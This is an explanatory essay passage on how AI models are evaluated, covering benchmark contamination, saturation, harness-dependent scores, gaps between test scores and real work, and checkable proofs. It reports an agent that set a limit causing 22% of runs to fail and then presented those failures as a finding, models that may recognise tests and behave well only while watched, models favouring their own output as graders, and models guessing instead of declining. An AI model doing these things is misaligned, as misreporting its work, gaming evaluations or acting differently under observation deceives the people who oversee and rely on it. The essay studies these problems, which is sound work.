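The new model did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but its alarms are not the most reliable, since sepsis is rarest there. Its many short visits may have raised its AUC, because a patient who leaves after a few hours is easy to classify as safe.

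The thresholds matter most for a hospital that wants to rely on another hospital's evidence. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Epic also adjusts the model to each site, so the four systems were not really testing the same classifier. External validation assumes that a hospital will use the model that others tested. Because that isn't the case here, each hospital needs to test its own version, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

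Some hospitals have kept using the first model despite the evidence against it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations still used the old version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

### Why shared tests worked

Hospitals can at least test a sepsis model on the task it will perform. Researchers who build general-purpose models rely mainly on benchmarks, shared sets of questions that descend from Highleyman's characters and the DARPA speech tests. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt examines why these tests worked. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test sets hidden, but they put them on the internet and tested on them repeatedly. More than 15,000 papers report results on one small collection of images, CIFAR-10.

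His answer is that researchers mainly needed to know which method was better, and rankings hold under conditions that make scores unreliable. The studies of MNIST and ImageNet had found this for new test images from similar sources. In a later experiment, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web material, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size, and trained the best-known networks on it from scratch. The networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

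In these comparisons, everyone trained on the same examples, so a higher rank reflected a better method. Each developer of a general-purpose model now collects its own training data, usually in secret. A model may therefore rank higher because its training data contained more material like the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam.

### Questions the model may have seen

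Contamination can raise a model's test score because the test questions or their answers are in its training data. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues looked for it with the method that Yadav and Bottou had used on the lost MNIST digits. They wrote about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set and gave both sets to many models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The best models of the time showed little or no drop, so they could evidently do the arithmetic even if they had seen the public problems in training.

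Developers can search their training data for copies of test questions, but rewording a question, even by accident, can easily hide it from a search for matching text. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions that such a search did not catch. The model scored about as well as GPT-4, then the leading model.

To compare models, Hardt favours giving every model the same practice material just before the test, but this works only if the tester can retrain them. Another remedy is to test models on something new. The research group Epoch AI uses Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that players have discussed online for years. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the group therefore also tried the sequel, released in 2026. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel.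 The sequel is easier, but top human players' estimated win rate rises only from 85% to about 95%, so familiarity with the old game cannot be the main reason for the model's success.

For the hardest problems, it is unclear what counts as a model having seen the answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe cases ranging from repeating a published solution to combining known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians also do.

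### A benchmark used up in fourteen months

Epoch AI built its FrontierMath benchmark from unpublished problems so that models could not have seen them. In July 2025 it added a top level, Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers had each turned a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer could check. The best score at launch was about 5%. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

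henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports how quickly this changed. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and AI models had between them solved every problem at least once. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. MNIST's 10,000 digits can still show which of two classifiers is better when both have error rates below 1%. On a test with about 40 problems, a perfect score and Astra's differ by a single answer.

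OpenAI had also found more errors in the problems than expected, so Epoch used two AI models to look for suspicious problems and had mathematicians check them. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had had wrong answers, a flawless mathematician could have scored only 62% on the original version. Older tests have the same fault to a lesser degree. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), two researchers in Colorado ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test. They settled 69 disputed answers and found that the official answer was wrong in 63 cases. Labelling errors hardly mattered when early character recognizers made more mistakes than the people who labelled their test data, but once a model makes fewer mistakes than the labellers, much of its measured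 error comes from wrong labels.

A correct final answer also does not prove that the model reasoned correctly. Models had solved a few Tier 4 problems by the launch, but their solutions relied on assumptions that were true but unjustified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

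### Testing a model or its surroundings

A held-out test also needs a fixed classifier and a fixed task. A general-purpose model usually works inside a "harness", software that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its commands. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9% for the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

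Both scores are correct. The foundation itself recorded the higher one with a different harness, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. The surrounding software alone made a difference of 37 points, so each score describes the model and harness together, and neither is reliable for someone who uses the model in a third harness. AutoPap's results similarly described the machine together with its laboratory.

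### From test scores to real work

When a post office tested a reading machine on its own mail, it measured how well the machine did the job it was bought for. Nobody uses a general-purpose model to answer benchmark questions, so a high benchmark score is useful only if it predicts success at other tasks.

Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment, with about the same information as a new employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these submissions if it had come from a person. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported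 those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Models did better on well-defined tasks, which are also the easiest to turn into benchmark questions.

The second round, in November, compared six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two were nearly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. The size of the gap is uncertain because this round, like the first, had only 11 tasks, so a model that completely succeeded on one task instead of completely failing it would average 9 points higher. Epoch's work is also unusual. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, GPT-6.2 Astra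 came first.

Even rankings, the reliable part of older benchmarks, now depend on the test. The table compares GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 using figures from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Hong and colleagues. Each index has its own scale.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
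| Epoch's general index | 166 | 164 |
| Epoch's software engineering index | 164 | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis's general index | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis's coding index | 67 | 70 |
| Epoch's own work tasks | 65% | 65% |

The two general indexes rank the models in opposite order. Hardt explains such instability by comparing a benchmark that combines many tasks to an election in which each task is a voter. Economists have long known that no way of combining votes is free of anomalies. Suppose a benchmark averages models' ranks over five tasks, and model A beats model B on three and loses to it on two. A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then a weaker model, C, is added, which comes last on the first three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither model's performance has changed.

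| | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. A benchmark that averages scores instead of ranks avoids this anomaly, but its order depends on how much weight each task gets.

A model can do much better on tests than at paid work. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 but succeeded on only 15.8% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, where people judge whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's work on freelance projects such as architecture or video. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this is the highest rate so far, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test began. A buyer who knew only the mathematics score would have greatly overestimated the model's success on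 these projects, and the original 2.5% was soon too low an estimate.

### Models that recognize a test

De Dombal's program could not detect whether a patient was part of a trial, but general-purpose models can often detect that they are being tested, because test questions tend to be tidier than real requests or resemble published tests. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish test conversations from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

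A model that can detect a test could behave well only while it is being tested. This danger is greater in tests of conduct, such as whether a model follows safety rules, than in tests of ability, because recognizing a test does not help a model solve a problem that is beyond it. Similarly, until regulators exposed it in 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars turned on the full pollution controls only during official tests. Measurements on ordinary roads helped regulators catch the company, and developers of AI models likewise need to monitor real use.

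### Guessing instead of declining

Postal machines could reject an address, and IDx-DR can reject a photograph. Similarly, a general-purpose model can decline to answer a question, but models differ greatly in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by asking factual questions. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, it calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. The first two columns below show its results from October and November 2026. The other columns apply these results to 1,000 questions, assuming for illustration that every model answers 600 correctly.

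| Model | Guessing rate | Wrong answers | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 236 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 200 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 44 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 16 | 3% |

A person could usually rely on an answer from the last model in this example, but more than a quarter of the first model's answers would be wrong. A model that declines too readily will withhold answers it would have got right. The guessing rate does not measure this loss, so a buyer also needs to know how many questions the model answers correctly.

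Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues argued in 2025 that benchmarks encourage guessing. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer. In Chow's terms, such a benchmark penalizes a rejection as much as an error, so t = 1. His rule is to decline when the chance of being right is below 1 − t, which here is zero, so the best policy is never to decline. Developers who compete for the highest score will tend to produce models that guess. Post offices avoided this problem because they counted a misread letter as more expensive than a rejected one.

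### Answers that can be checked

Some general-purpose models can give the evidence needed to check their answers, which few earlier classifiers could do. A radiologist could look at the spot that ImageChecker had marked, but might still misjudge it. When a model writes a mathematical proof for the proof checker Lean, a small program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, without relying on such judgement. The result is the same whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust or understand the model.

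On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes the proof language Lean. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the preprints because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Human readers can easily miss this kind of mistake, which a complete Lean proof cannot contain.

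The model made progress on roughly 9% of the about 4,000 problems it had been given. A cheque reader with that success rate would have been worthless, but a low rate can be acceptable in mathematics because a checker can discard the failures, and the proofs that remain are as certain as any others. Readers still have to follow the argument themselves in the 400 or so manuscripts without such code.

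After a proof has been checked, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. For example, if someone formalizes a conjecture about positive whole numbers in a way that also includes zero, and it fails for zero, a model can disprove the formal version in one line without addressing the original conjecture.

A mathematician also cannot judge from a collection of successes how likely a model is to solve the next problem. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". They chose 68 open problems in advance and gave five models the same budget, $300 per problem, to prove or disprove them in Lean, which checks proofs automatically. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others none. No model could have memorized a known answer, because the problems were unsolved. The study kept the older practice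 of fixing a test in advance and added the new advantage of checkable answers.

Most work has no such checker. A person had to look at Claude Fable 5.1's chart for Epoch to see that it was too cluttered to read. Human graders are slow and expensive, and the models now surpass their knowledge in some subjects, so researchers increasingly use one model to grade another. Epoch found in its November tests that models rated their own output above better work by people. Statisticians can correct for such a bias by having people grade a sample of the answers. But Hardt points out that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers people grade would.
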